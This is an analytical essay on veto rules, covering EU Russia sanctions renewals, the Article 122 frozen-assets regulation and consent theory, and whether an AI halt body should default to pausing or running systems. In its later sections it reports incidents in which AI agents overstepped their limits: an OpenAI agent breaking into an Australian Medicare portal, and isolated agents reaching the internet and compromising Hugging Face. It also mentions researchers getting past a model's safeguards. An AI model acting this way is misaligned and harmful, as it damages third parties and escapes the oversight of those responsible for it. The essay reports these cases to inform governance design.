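The economic sanctions and the listings expire separately. On the old schedule, they had twelve deadlines in total over three years, with a 96% chance of at least one refusal. If leaders keep to annual renewals of the economic sanctions, the new schedule has three deadlines for those sanctions and one for the listings, which lowers the chance to 66%. A smaller list, for people and companies involved in Russia's destabilising activities in other countries, adds three deadlines to either schedule because the EU was already renewing it yearly.

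Here, a refusal means that a government makes a demand the others have to answer, and most demands end in a bargain. The 1% figure is illustrative, and in practice a few governments make most of the refusals. Longer terms also let a government demand more at each renewal. A government that holds out in 2029 can ask for more than it could have for six months of sanctions, because the others will want another three years.

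The length of the term also affects which governments have a useful veto. Until 2029, removing a name takes a new unanimous decision, so Latvia can protect any listing by refusing. When the term ends, keeping the listings takes a unanimous decision, so any government that wants a name removed can block renewal. Under the six-month cycle, governments had that chance twice a year. But a longer term makes mistakes harder to correct, since someone wrongly listed may have to wait for a court ruling or for all 27 governments to agree.

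### The frozen assets and Article 122

The freeze on the Russian central bank's €210 billion used to depend on the same six-monthly vote as the economic sanctions. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The EU can reimpose a trade ban that lapses, but it probably could not recover money that had gone back to Moscow. In December 2025 the Council took the freeze out of the renewal cycle.

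It did so by changing the legal basis. Sanctions are part of foreign policy, where each government has a veto. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers economic policy instead. Its first paragraph lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority if the Commission proposes them. A qualified majority normally requires 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, with 65% of the EU's population.

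The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) gives an economic argument for using this article:

1. The war has already hurt the EU's economy. Growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points below forecast in the median member state.
2. If Russia got its money back, it would probably spend it on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts inside the EU.
3. Those acts would do serious further damage to the EU's economy.
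4. A ban on returning the money is therefore a response to an economic emergency.

The Council adopted the regulation on 12 December 2025, and the ban has no expiry date. According to *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), the ban can end only after Russia stops its war, Russia provides reparations to Ukraine, and Russia's actions no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Commission would then have to propose an amendment, and the Council would have to adopt it by qualified majority. The Commission must review the regulation every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but the ban continues if a review leads to no decision.

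The freeze now continues by default, although the regulation describes it as temporary. Before the change, one government could release the money by refusing to renew the freeze. Now thirteen governments can block the release, as can a smaller group of at least four with more than 35% of the population. The Commission can also block it by making no proposal.

The Council removed the freeze's six-month limit and replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting at the same time. If it had only removed the limit, one government could have kept the money frozen forever. If it had only changed the voting rule, no single government could have released the money, but supporters of the freeze would have had to assemble 15 states twice a year to renew it. Together, the changes meant that no single government could veto either continuing the freeze or ending it.

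Critics object that the Council used an economic article, Article 122, for a foreign policy decision. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze still mainly serves foreign policy, so adopting it by majority vote breaches the treaties. The argument has force because most hostile acts by a foreign power have some economic cost. If that cost is enough to justify Article 122, governments could avoid the foreign policy veto in many other cases. The Council's best reply is that the regulation deals with a very large sum held in the EU and specific harms that the money could finance, so it does not depend on a vague link to the economy.

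Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the freeze but reportedly added a statement to the minutes that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. The procedure gave the European Parliament no vote. Only nine days passed between the Commission's proposal and its adoption, and SIEPS notes that this gave national parliaments little opportunity to examine the proposal.

SIEPS also warned that Hungary, having lost one veto, might use its others more freely. Hungary did block the 20th package and obstruct the loan two months later. Its stated reason was the oil pipeline, and the coming election is another possible explanation, so it is unclear whether the December vote contributed.

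Hungary and the Bank of Russia both challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. Hungary asked for its annulment, as the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) records. The Bank of Russia objected to the indefinite ban on transfers and alleged a lack of judicial protection and the violation of fundamental rights, according to JURIST's *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets*. The bank later filed a second case, against a regulation that lets the EU draw on the frozen assets to service its loan to Ukraine.

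SIEPS thinks the court would probably keep the freeze in effect even if it found Article 122 to be the wrong legal basis. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed a separate Hungarian case about the revenues from the frozen assets because it had no jurisdiction over the foreign policy choices involved (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). The Council avoided the veto by treating the freeze as economic policy, but this made it harder to argue that the courts have no jurisdiction over it.

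### What carries over to an AI pause

If an AI pause expired unless every member agreed to renew it, its firmest supporters would be in Latvia's position, because they could not reject another member's demands for an extension without ending the pause. A 90-day pause would come up for renewal twelve times in three years, twice as often as a six-month sanction.

In the EU, governments that held out usually agreed in return for an exemption or a side payment, and the sanctions as a whole survived. An exemption could do more damage to an AI pause. Removing two billionaires from a sanctions list doesn't affect the other listings. But if a pause covers ten models and one government demands an exemption for its own company's best model, that model may be the most dangerous of the ten.

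A government might also be more willing to let an AI pause lapse than to let the sanctions lapse. Hungary would have angered 26 partners if it had blocked renewal, for uncertain gains such as cheaper energy or Russian goodwill. A government with a leading AI company could switch on a valuable system the day after a pause lapsed. EU governments also need one another for budgets, energy and defence, so they have many favours to trade or withhold. A halt body that deals only with AI would have fewer. The EU's unbroken run of renewals is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to how an AI pause would fare.

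Someone who wants a name removed from the sanctions list needs to persuade or pressure only one government to hold out. Erdoğan reportedly worked through Slovakia, and Fridman was already suing Luxembourg when it took up his case. An AI company could likewise concentrate its lobbying, investment or lawsuits on whichever member of the halt body seemed most likely to give way.

The Article 122 solution would be harder to copy because the EU already had a treaty article that allowed majority voting, a Commission to make proposals and courts to hear complaints. A new halt body would have only the powers in its founding agreement, so drafters who want a way around the veto would have to include one before the first dispute.

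Who controls the thing being stopped also matters. Most of the frozen money is in Belgium, which accepted the regulation, so the majority did not need Hungary to do anything. A majority that voted to pause an AI system would need the outvoted country's cooperation if the data centre were there.

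## Whether the existing state deserves the protection of a veto

When the EU moved decisions about Russia's frozen assets to majority voting, Hungary lost its veto and challenged the change in court. Defenders of unanimity would say that more was at stake than Hungary's bargaining power, because a veto ensures that nobody has to bear a change they did not accept. If they are right, the existing state of affairs deserves protection even when most members want to change it.

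### Consent as proof that nobody loses

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that if a public project is worth more to people than it costs, some division of the taxes would leave everyone better off, so everyone could vote for it. If no division wins everyone's consent, somebody probably expects to end up worse off.

Suppose five families are considering a bridge that costs $80,000. It is worth $60,000 to one family, $15,000 to another, $10,000 each to two more and $5,000 to the last, for a total of $100,000. If they split the cost equally, each pays $16,000, so four of the five would lose money and vote no. If each family instead pays 80% of what the bridge is worth to it, the payments still cover the cost, and all five gain and would vote yes. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and Wicksell's followers hold that unanimous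 consent is the only sure sign of one.

The consent has to be real, and a consensus rule offers weaker evidence of it than a vote. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, notes that a decision nobody openly opposes can reflect anything from full agreement to domination by one member. A government that stays silent for fear of angering an ally has not shown that it expects to gain.

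### Two costs of a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) turned Wicksell's test into a theory of voting rules. It imagines a person choosing a rule before knowing which side of later votes they will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this person weighs two costs, both of which depend on *Nₐ*, the number of people out of *N* who must agree:

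total cost = *C*(*Nₐ*) + *D*(*Nₐ*)

*C* is the harm the person expects from other people's decisions. It is highest when anyone can act for the whole group. If any resident can order the city to repair their street, each will order too many repairs, because other residents pay most of the bill. *C* falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity, since nobody has to accept a decision that hurts them.

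*D* is the cost of reaching agreement, which increases with *Nₐ*. It rises steeply near unanimity, where members gain most by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock think it might approach infinity in large groups if it includes the value of agreements that members never reach.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total of *C* and *D*. Suppose that in a group of five, *C* is 20 and *D* is 10 when three must agree, *C* is 8 and *D* is 15 when four must, and *C* is 0 and *D* is 40 when all five must. The totals are 30, 23 and 40, so the person should choose the rule that requires four votes.

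Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimity as the benchmark because it would always be the best rule if reaching agreement took no time or effort. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they call majority rule one of many "practical expedients" that people accept because full agreement is hard to reach, and they see nothing special about 51%. They also expect people to want different rules for different decisions, with something close to unanimity where a decision could take away someone's property or rights.

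### The reply from Barry and Rae

The British philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that members can also use an "offensive veto", blocking a worthwhile project to extract a privilege, much as Greece did with new sanctions on Russia. This weakens Wicksell's test because a member may vote no only in the hope of a better offer, though a yes vote may still show that it expects to gain.

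Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that universal consent is an impossible ideal. When members disagree about a change, some of them must live with a result they reject whether or not it is made, and a unanimity rule only determines which ones. A government that leaves the law alone has still chosen a policy, and people can go on harming one another under it. Rae remarks that a unanimity rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's child went hungry.

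Buchanan and Tullock count the harm of a blocked change in *D*, among the costs of failing to agree. *C* covers only harm from decisions that "change the status quo", in Miller and Vanberg's words. *C* can therefore reach zero under unanimity while people are still suffering, and their suffering is the same whichever cost includes it.

Free-market critics made a similar complaint. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, quoted by the Mises Institute, called the unanimity rule "fallacious support for the status quo".

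Tullock (1975), in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, answered with a defence of markets, where people trade by consent. He argued that markets are Pareto efficient when trades don't affect third parties, and nearly so when the effects are trivial, which he considered the usual case. On redistribution, he noted that modern welfare states mostly move money within the middle class, with relatively little going from rich to poor.

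Tullock's first point applies well to ordinary purchases, because it matters little which state a rule protects when a trade barely affects anyone else. It applies much less well to a halt body, which governments would create because an AI system might seriously harm people who never chose to use it. His second point is a reason to doubt what governments achieve by acting without consent, but it doesn't show that the people harmed by inaction have consented.

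Munger and Vanberg (2021) offer a later and stronger defence in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. They accept that the charge of favouring the status quo is serious, but ask what standard the critics would use instead of agreement to judge whether a change is legitimate. Without one, they argue, reformers impose their own values. Buchanan had made this point in 1975, asking "who are you and I to impose our private values" on everyone else.

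That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know what is best for five countries. But it applies equally to whoever benefits from the existing state, since that state also imposes somebody's values. According to an essay in the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), Buchanan gave the status quo no moral weight and treated it only as a matter of analysis. If so, his theory explains why reformers have to start from the status quo, but it does not show that the status quo should stand when they cannot agree.

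### A factory and its neighbours

Buchanan and Tullock tested their theory on a factory whose smoke reaches nearby homes. Suppose the smoke costs each of four households $25,000 a year in repairs and ill health, and a filter would cost the factory $60,000 a year. All five parties must agree to any change.

If the default is that the factory emits smoke, the households need its consent to get clean air. They can offer the factory $70,000 a year to install a filter, which leaves it $10,000 better off and saves the households $30,000 in total. Buchanan and Tullock propose a similar solution, in which a tax on the homeowners harmed by the smoke pays for the factory's equipment.

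If clean air is the starting point, the factory needs every household's consent to emit smoke. It would pay at most $60,000 for that consent, the price of the filter. The smoke would cost the households $100,000, so they refuse and the factory buys the filter.

In both cases the air ends up clean and nobody has to accept a change against their will. But the households are $70,000 a year better off in the second case, because unanimity protected whatever each side had at the start.

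The starting point matters even more when bargaining fails. Suppose the factory is already smoking and the households can spare only $40,000 a year, which is too little to pay for the filter, so the smoke continues. Buchanan and Tullock write that if no compensation scheme is possible, even ignoring the cost of organising one, the harm is "only apparent and not real". By that test, smoke that makes families ill might not count as a real harm if they are too poor to pay to stop it.

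Now suppose clean air is the starting point and the filter costs $140,000. The factory could pay each household $30,000 for permission to smoke, and everyone would gain. But if one household demands $60,000, the total rises to $150,000 and the factory buys the filter instead. This time the holdout keeps the air clean, even though the filter costs more than the harm the smoke would have done.

Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of unanimity, which lead to these two starting points. In the individual version, any people who agree may go ahead, so the factory can smoke if its owner, workers and customers are willing. In the collective version, nobody may act until the whole community approves, so the air stays clean. The essay places Buchanan and Tullock in the collective camp, although in their own example the factory smokes until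 somebody pays the owner to stop.

Letting whoever arrived first set the starting point is a rule about fairness, and it needs its own defence. It would favour clean air if the houses are older than the factory, but the neighbours may never have consented to the rule.

A law can also fix the starting point in advance. Buchanan and Tullock mention town planning rules that list the permitted uses of each plot and may require nearly all the neighbours to approve a change. It is clear what the neighbours are consenting to because the planners have already decided what counts as a change.

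According to Rae, Wicksell's system required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it. An existing programme would have had no protection, because a single refusal could end it. In the terms used for halt bodies, Wicksell also chose a fixed fallback of no spending, much as the EU's sanctions lapse unless every government renews them.

### Who consented to a running AI system

Suppose a company released an AI model in March, and in June four of five governments want to halt it. If the default is the situation in June, halting the model is the change. A halt would hurt the company and the hospitals that now use the model, so the fifth government can argue that its veto protects them from a loss they did not agree to.

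If the starting point is the world in February, the model's release was a change that the company and its customers agreed to, but the people a dangerous model might harm did not. On this view, the other four governments should have had a veto in March, and the model should stay off until all five approve it.

Neither running the model nor halting it has everyone's consent. A patient whose hospital relies on the model may never have agreed to its introduction or removal. People in countries outside the halt body have no vote, though the model could affect them too. Even within the body, governments consent on behalf of citizens who may disagree.

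Buchanan and Tullock advise requiring near-unanimity for decisions that could do severe damage. That advice could apply to halting an AI system, which could destroy a company's most valuable product, or to releasing one, which could endanger the public. If near-unanimity is required for halts, the system keeps running unless nearly everyone agrees to stop it, whereas requiring it for releases keeps the system paused by default.

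Treating the status quo as the default also rewards whoever acts first. A company that expects a unanimity rule next year could release its model this year, and a single friendly government could then keep it running by vetoing a halt. If the default were a pause that covered existing models, the company would gain much less by releasing early.

Munger and Vanberg explain that Buchanan wanted the winners from a change to pay the losers, so that the losers could actually consent. The four governments could pay a company for revenue lost during a halt, but nobody could compensate people the model had killed. That difference is a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but it depends on comparing the harms, which the consent argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

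Buchanan and Tullock also answer that people who disagree about a particular decision might still agree on the rule for making it, if they choose the rule before they know how it will affect them. Five governments could agree on a default this way, before anyone knows which of them will host the dangerous system.

The governments that would negotiate a halt treaty already know much about their future roles. The United States and China expect to host leading systems, while most small states do not. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. Without a treaty, AI systems keep running, so a government that prefers this can refuse to sign until the others accept running as the treaty's default. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that any rule for choosing rules must itself be chosen under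 some rule, and they assume unanimity at the first stage.

A veto can also have a practical justification that does not depend on consent. Rae observes that a consensus rule is self-enforcing when any member could destroy the benefits of cooperation by leaving, as in an alliance between roughly equal powers. If a halt would be useless unless both China and the United States took part, either could block it by staying out, whatever the treaty says about voting. This power is a reason to seek their agreement, but it doesn't make the running system legitimate.

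### Why governments choose vetoes anyway

Governments may want vetoes because losses weigh on them more than gains. Psychologists call this loss aversion. Gould and Rablen (2024), in *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, looked for it in the rules that EU leaders chose for their own Council. In their model, a government does not yet know what proposals it will face. It expects to gain from each one with probability *p*, and otherwise to lose the same amount. It counts a loss λ times as heavily as a gain, so it scores a voting rule like this:

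score = chance that a proposal it wants passes − λ × chance that a proposal it opposes passes

The table applies this to five governments that are each equally likely to want or oppose a proposal, with scores in percentage points.

| Votes needed | A wanted change passes | An unwanted change passes | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 | Score if λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8 | 3.1 | −59.4 |
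| Four | 15.6% | 3.1% | 12.5 | 9.4 | −3.1 |
| All five | 3.1% | 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A government that weighs gains and losses equally prefers a simple majority, consistent with Rae's 1969 result. One that counts losses twice as heavily as gains prefers requiring four votes, and one that counts them more than four times as heavily (λ > 4) prefers unanimity.

Gould and Rablen then worked backwards from the EU's present qualified majority rule, which leaders negotiated in 2007. Under that rule, a proposal can also pass without the required share of the population if no more than three states oppose it. They modelled the talks as a bargain among 27 governments, with unanimity as the fallback if the talks failed. To estimate *p*, they used 528 Council votes held under the previous rule. Governments voted in favour 97.5% of the time, and no proposal failed. After allowing for the European Commission's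 habit of proposing only what is likely to pass, they put *p* at about 97.3%.

If λ is between 5.75 and 6.33, the bargain produces the rule that leaders chose. Ordinary people typically weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, which is a λ of about 2. The same method gives a λ of about 2 for the Council's first majority rule, in 1958, between 2.9 and 3.8 for the next four, and 5.6 for the rule that took effect in 2004. A Swedish official who witnessed the talks on the 2004 rule recalled that governments cared mostly about their ability to block decisions.

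In the model, leaders with the estimated loss aversion (λ) accept majority voting only in policy areas where each expects to gain from more than about 85% of proposals. That threshold would fall to 65% if they were only as loss-averse as ordinary people, and to 35% if they weighed gains and losses equally. If governments disagreed about AI as they do about tax or defence, they might therefore insist on unanimity even where their citizens, by the same calculation, would accept majority voting.

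Gould and Rablen suggest that elections may favour loss-averse politicians, or that the pressure of a high-stakes negotiation may make normal people unusually cautious. Leaders would also choose the same rule, without any bias, if they had reason to expect bad decisions to do more harm than good decisions do good. The model excludes this third explanation by assuming that the harm and the benefit are equal. The exact figure also depends on the method, since Gould and Rablen's 2018 draft gives 4.4 for the same rule.

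The model measures gains and losses from the status quo, so a leader's caution also depends on the starting point. If AI systems are running when the talks begin, a leader whose system is profitable will see a halt as a loss and want a veto over halts. If the systems are already off, the same leader may see a dangerous restart as the loss and want a veto over restarts.

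## Weighing a wrongful halt against a wrongful run

Loss aversion may explain which vetoes leaders ask for, but to judge which default is better, a drafter has to compare a wrongful halt, which stops a safe system, with a wrongful run, which leaves a dangerous one running. When the members of a halt body cannot agree, the default determines which mistake they risk.

### The cost threshold

Let *q* be the chance that the system is dangerous, given that the members have failed to agree. Let *D* be the loss from leaving a dangerous system running and *C* the loss from stopping a safe one. A running default does damage only if the system is dangerous, so its expected loss is *qD*. A pause default does damage only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*C*. The pause default costs less when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as

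*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If a wrongful run would cost $50 billion and a wrongful halt $1 billion, pausing is the cheaper default when *q*, the probability that running is wrong, is above 1/51, or about 2%. At a *q* of 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion if the default is to run and $0.95 billion if it is to pause. At a *q* of 1%, the expected losses are $0.5 billion and $0.99 billion, so running is the cheaper default.

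The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 4.8% if a wrongful run is twenty times as bad as a wrongful halt, and 50% if they are equally bad. Governments that cannot agree on dollar figures may still agree on a rough ratio.

Both losses should include only what the halt would change. *D* should exclude damage that a rival's model would do anyway while this one is off, and *C* should exclude benefits that users can get from another model. In June 2026, for example, a US order took Claude Fable 5 offline after a report that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that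 result, but if it is right, the halt did very little to prevent the harm it was aimed at.

### What a split vote reveals

The votes are evidence about *q*. In the five-member example, each vote to halt multiplies the odds of danger by 8 and each vote against divides them by 4.5, so a four-to-one vote to halt multiplies them by about 910. If 1% of the systems that come before the body are dangerous, the odds before the vote are 1 to 99. After the vote they are 9.2 to 1, which means the chance that the system is dangerous is 90%.

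| Votes to halt | How often a dangerous system gets this vote | How often a safe system gets it | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6% | 33% | 0.02% |
| Two | 5% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Three | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Four | 41% | 0.05% | 90% |

With a threshold of 2%, the body should halt the system after three or four votes to halt and let it run after one or two, which is what a simple majority rule would do. Under unanimity, the default decides all four kinds of split the same way, so a drafter choosing it in advance needs the average *q* across all four.

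That average is 1.6%, much lower than 90%. About 67% of dangerous systems produce a split vote, but so do 41% of safe ones, usually because one member raises a false alarm. A split vote alone therefore raises the chance of danger only slightly from the initial 1%. The average is just below the 2% threshold, so the running default is slightly better overall, even though it is clearly the wrong choice after a vote of four to one. If 2% of systems were dangerous instead of 1%, the average would be 3.2% and the pause default would be better.

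These figures assume that members judge independently and honestly. The same four-to-one vote can mean something very different if they don't:

| How the members reached a four-to-one vote to halt | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| All five judged independently | 90% |
| The fifth would have refused whatever the evidence | 98% |
| Two of the four would have voted to halt whatever the evidence | 13% |
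| All four followed the same laboratory's report | 1.8% |

In the last case the four votes count as one, because three of the members are repeating what the laboratory found. The laboratory's report raises the estimated chance of danger to about 7.5%, and the fifth member's independent doubt lowers it to 1.8%. The four-to-one vote therefore falls short of the threshold.

Hidden motives can move the figure in either direction. If the fifth government is protecting its own company, its refusal is not evidence about safety and the others should ignore it. If two of the four want to hold back a competitor, only the other two votes are evidence of danger.

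Outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind a warning. Fortune (2026) asked whether Amazon was a "frenemy" of Anthropic, since findings by Amazon's researchers reached the White House and led to the June order. Yet Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it stood to lose from a halt. A warning from a party that would lose from a halt deserves more weight than the same warning from a rival. By that reasoning, a government's vote to halt its own company's system is the most informative vote the body can receive.

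### How long the deadlock lasts

If both losses grow in proportion to the length of a deadlock, that length doesn't affect the threshold. If a wrongful halt costs $100 million a day and a wrongful run costs $5 billion a day, the ratio between the losses is the same after a hundred days as after one.

The expected loss from a disaster that can happen only once levels off over time. Suppose a dangerous system has a 1% chance each day of causing $1 trillion of irreversible harm, while halting a safe one costs $100 million a day. The chance that the disaster has already happened rises quickly at first and then flattens as it nears 100%, but the cost of the halt keeps growing by the same amount each day.

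| Length of deadlock | Expected loss from a wrongful run | Loss from a wrongful halt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1.0% |
| 30 days | $260 billion | $3 billion | 1.1% |
| One year | $974 billion | $36.5 billion | 3.6% |
| Five years | $1,000 billion | $182.5 billion | 15% |

A pause default is therefore easier to justify when members can expect to settle their disagreement within weeks. If they might be stuck for years, as WTO members have been over appeal judges, the benefits lost to a wrongful halt become a much larger part of the comparison. The table is based on the assumption that a halt does the same harm every day. A long halt would do less harm if customers found substitutes, and might do more if a research programme were abandoned.

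A short pause can also give evaluators time to find out whether the system is dangerous. If they need 30 days, the pause costs at most $3 billion in this example. If the system runs during those 30 days and is dangerous, there is a 26% chance that the disaster happens before they finish, and no later vote can undo it.

Deadlocks also end for different reasons under the two defaults. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make governments accept coordination they had resisted, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under a running default, a visible accident might persuade the last holdout to agree to a halt. Waiting for an accident is tolerable only if people can repair the damage.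 A wrongful pause may last longer than a wrongful run because it rarely causes harm that people can see. Nobody can identify the patient whom an unavailable system would have saved.

### The case for a pause default

Some AI companies describe the possible harm as irreversible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a document it filed with US regulators before its planned sale of shares to the public. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely the harm is, but better evidence that a leading developer cannot rule it out.

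Even a tiny chance of extinction greatly increases *D*. If each life is valued at $10 million, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, not counting anyone who might have been born later. A one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous system kills everyone during the deadlock adds $80 billion to *D*.

People may also take months to discover what a system has done. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

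Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access, so the direct harm was probably small. But the government could have taken just as long to learn of a worse breach.

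For those 83 days, no government could have proposed halting the agent, because none knew what it had done. It would have kept running under a running default, and also under a pause default that begins only when someone calls a vote. To protect against slow detection, a pause default has to require developers to get permission before they start an activity. It also has to cover work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened during internal training and evaluation, so a rule for released products would not have covered this agent.

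Even if a danger is detected quickly, a halt body may not know which system to halt. Perez describes a security test in July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, five governments could have agreed that something was dangerous without knowing what to switch off.

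Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The database collects cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show what share of AI systems are dangerous, and in some of the cases no stop was possible. Still, the result gives little reason to expect people to step in once a running system does harm.

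### The case for a running default

A halt can hurt people as soon as it begins. The June 2026 order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the effect on businesses went well beyond the foreign nationals the order targeted. Companies had connected the models to internal tools and to agents that send them data automatically. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 15 days when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early users.

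Anthropic's revenue roughly indicates the cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts that revenue at $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If all of Anthropic's services had stopped for the nineteen days of the halt, it would have lost about $1.7 billion at that rate. The real loss was probably far smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of *C*, because many customers value a service at more than they pay for it and some of the revenue one company loses goes to its competitors.

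Lifting a halt doesn't undo all of its effects. The filter that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company's prospectus warned investors that similar government actions could recur and harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, citing the need to disclose the order rather than lost demand.

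The June halt covered two new models from one company. A halt that covered several established providers could do far more damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the major providers failed at the same time, the systems that depend on them could collapse, "from banking to healthcare to food distribution". They are describing an accident, but a lawful halt that cut off a hospital's service without warning would have much the same effect on the hospital.

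A halt can also cause deaths by delaying benefits. Suppose an AI system is helping to develop a treatment that will save 100,000 lives a year, and a 30-day halt delays the treatment by 30 days. About 8,200 more people would die. At $10 million a life, that adds $82 billion to *C*, roughly as much as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds to *D*. Anyone who counts remote disasters in the comparison therefore has to count remote benefits too.

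Under a pause default, a government may also use its veto to keep a rival's safe system off. If each of the four governments other than the system's own has a 10% chance of refusing a restart for commercial or strategic reasons, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. Under a running default, usually only the system's home government has such a motive to refuse. Refusals made for advantage also lower *q*, because they produce deadlocks over systems that nobody thinks are dangerous.

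A strict standard could have wide effects even when applied in good faith. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, that rule would stop almost every new release, because no company can make perfect safeguards. It still accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to home-grown alternatives. If customers move to systems that the halt body cannot stop, a pause reduces the benefits by more than it reduces the danger.

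A stopped system also produces less evidence. Engineers can test it in a laboratory, but they learn nothing new about how it behaves with millions of users, which a doubtful government may want to know before it agrees to a restart.

### Three systems, three thresholds

Both cases are strong, but they don't apply equally to every system. The three example systems each face a 30-day deadlock. The dollar figures are illustrative, and *q* is the 1.6% average for a split vote.

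| System | *C* | *D* | Threshold | Expected loss under a running default | Expected loss under a pause default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | 1.0% | $0.33 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Deployed general model | $3 billion | $20 billion | 13% | $0.33 billion | $2.95 billion |
| System that controls a power grid | $2 billion | $4 billion | 33% | $0.07 billion | $1.97 billion |

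The pause default is cheaper for the training run, and the running default is cheaper for the other two.

Nobody relies on a model that is still in training, so wrongfully halting a training run mainly leaves expensive chips idle and delays later benefits. A wrongful run could do as much harm as one involving a deployed model, because the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both involved agents that had not been released. However, the result is sensitive to the share of new runs that are dangerous. If that share is 0.5% instead of 1%, *q* falls to 0.8% and the running default has the lower expected loss.

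The cost of a halt also depends on whether competitors have to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. If a halt on one developer's run let its rivals pull ahead and raised *C* to $1 billion, the threshold would be 4.8% and the running default would be cheaper. A pause that applied to every developer would avoid most of that cost, so a common rule for new runs is easier to defend than a power to stop one company's run.

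The $3 billion for the deployed general model is slightly more than Anthropic earned in an average 30 days in early 2026, so it represents the loss of a whole provider. If customers could get 90% of the benefit from other models, *C* would fall to $0.3 billion, the threshold would drop to 1.5%, and the pause default would be slightly cheaper. But if those models could also do 90% of the harm, *D* would fall to $2 billion and the threshold would return to 13%. Both effects were present to some extent in the Fable 5 case, since customers and attackers could use other models.

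The size of the worst case matters even more. A three-in-a-million chance of extinction during the deadlock would raise *D* to $260 billion and lower the threshold to 1.1%, which favours a pause. Adding the delayed medical treatment to *C* would then raise the threshold to 25% and favour running instead. Nobody can measure such a small chance for a new kind of system, so governments that agree on everything else could still disagree about this default. The votes are a more reliable basis for deciding. After three independent votes to halt, the chance of danger is 20%, enough to justify a halt at the original threshold of 13%.

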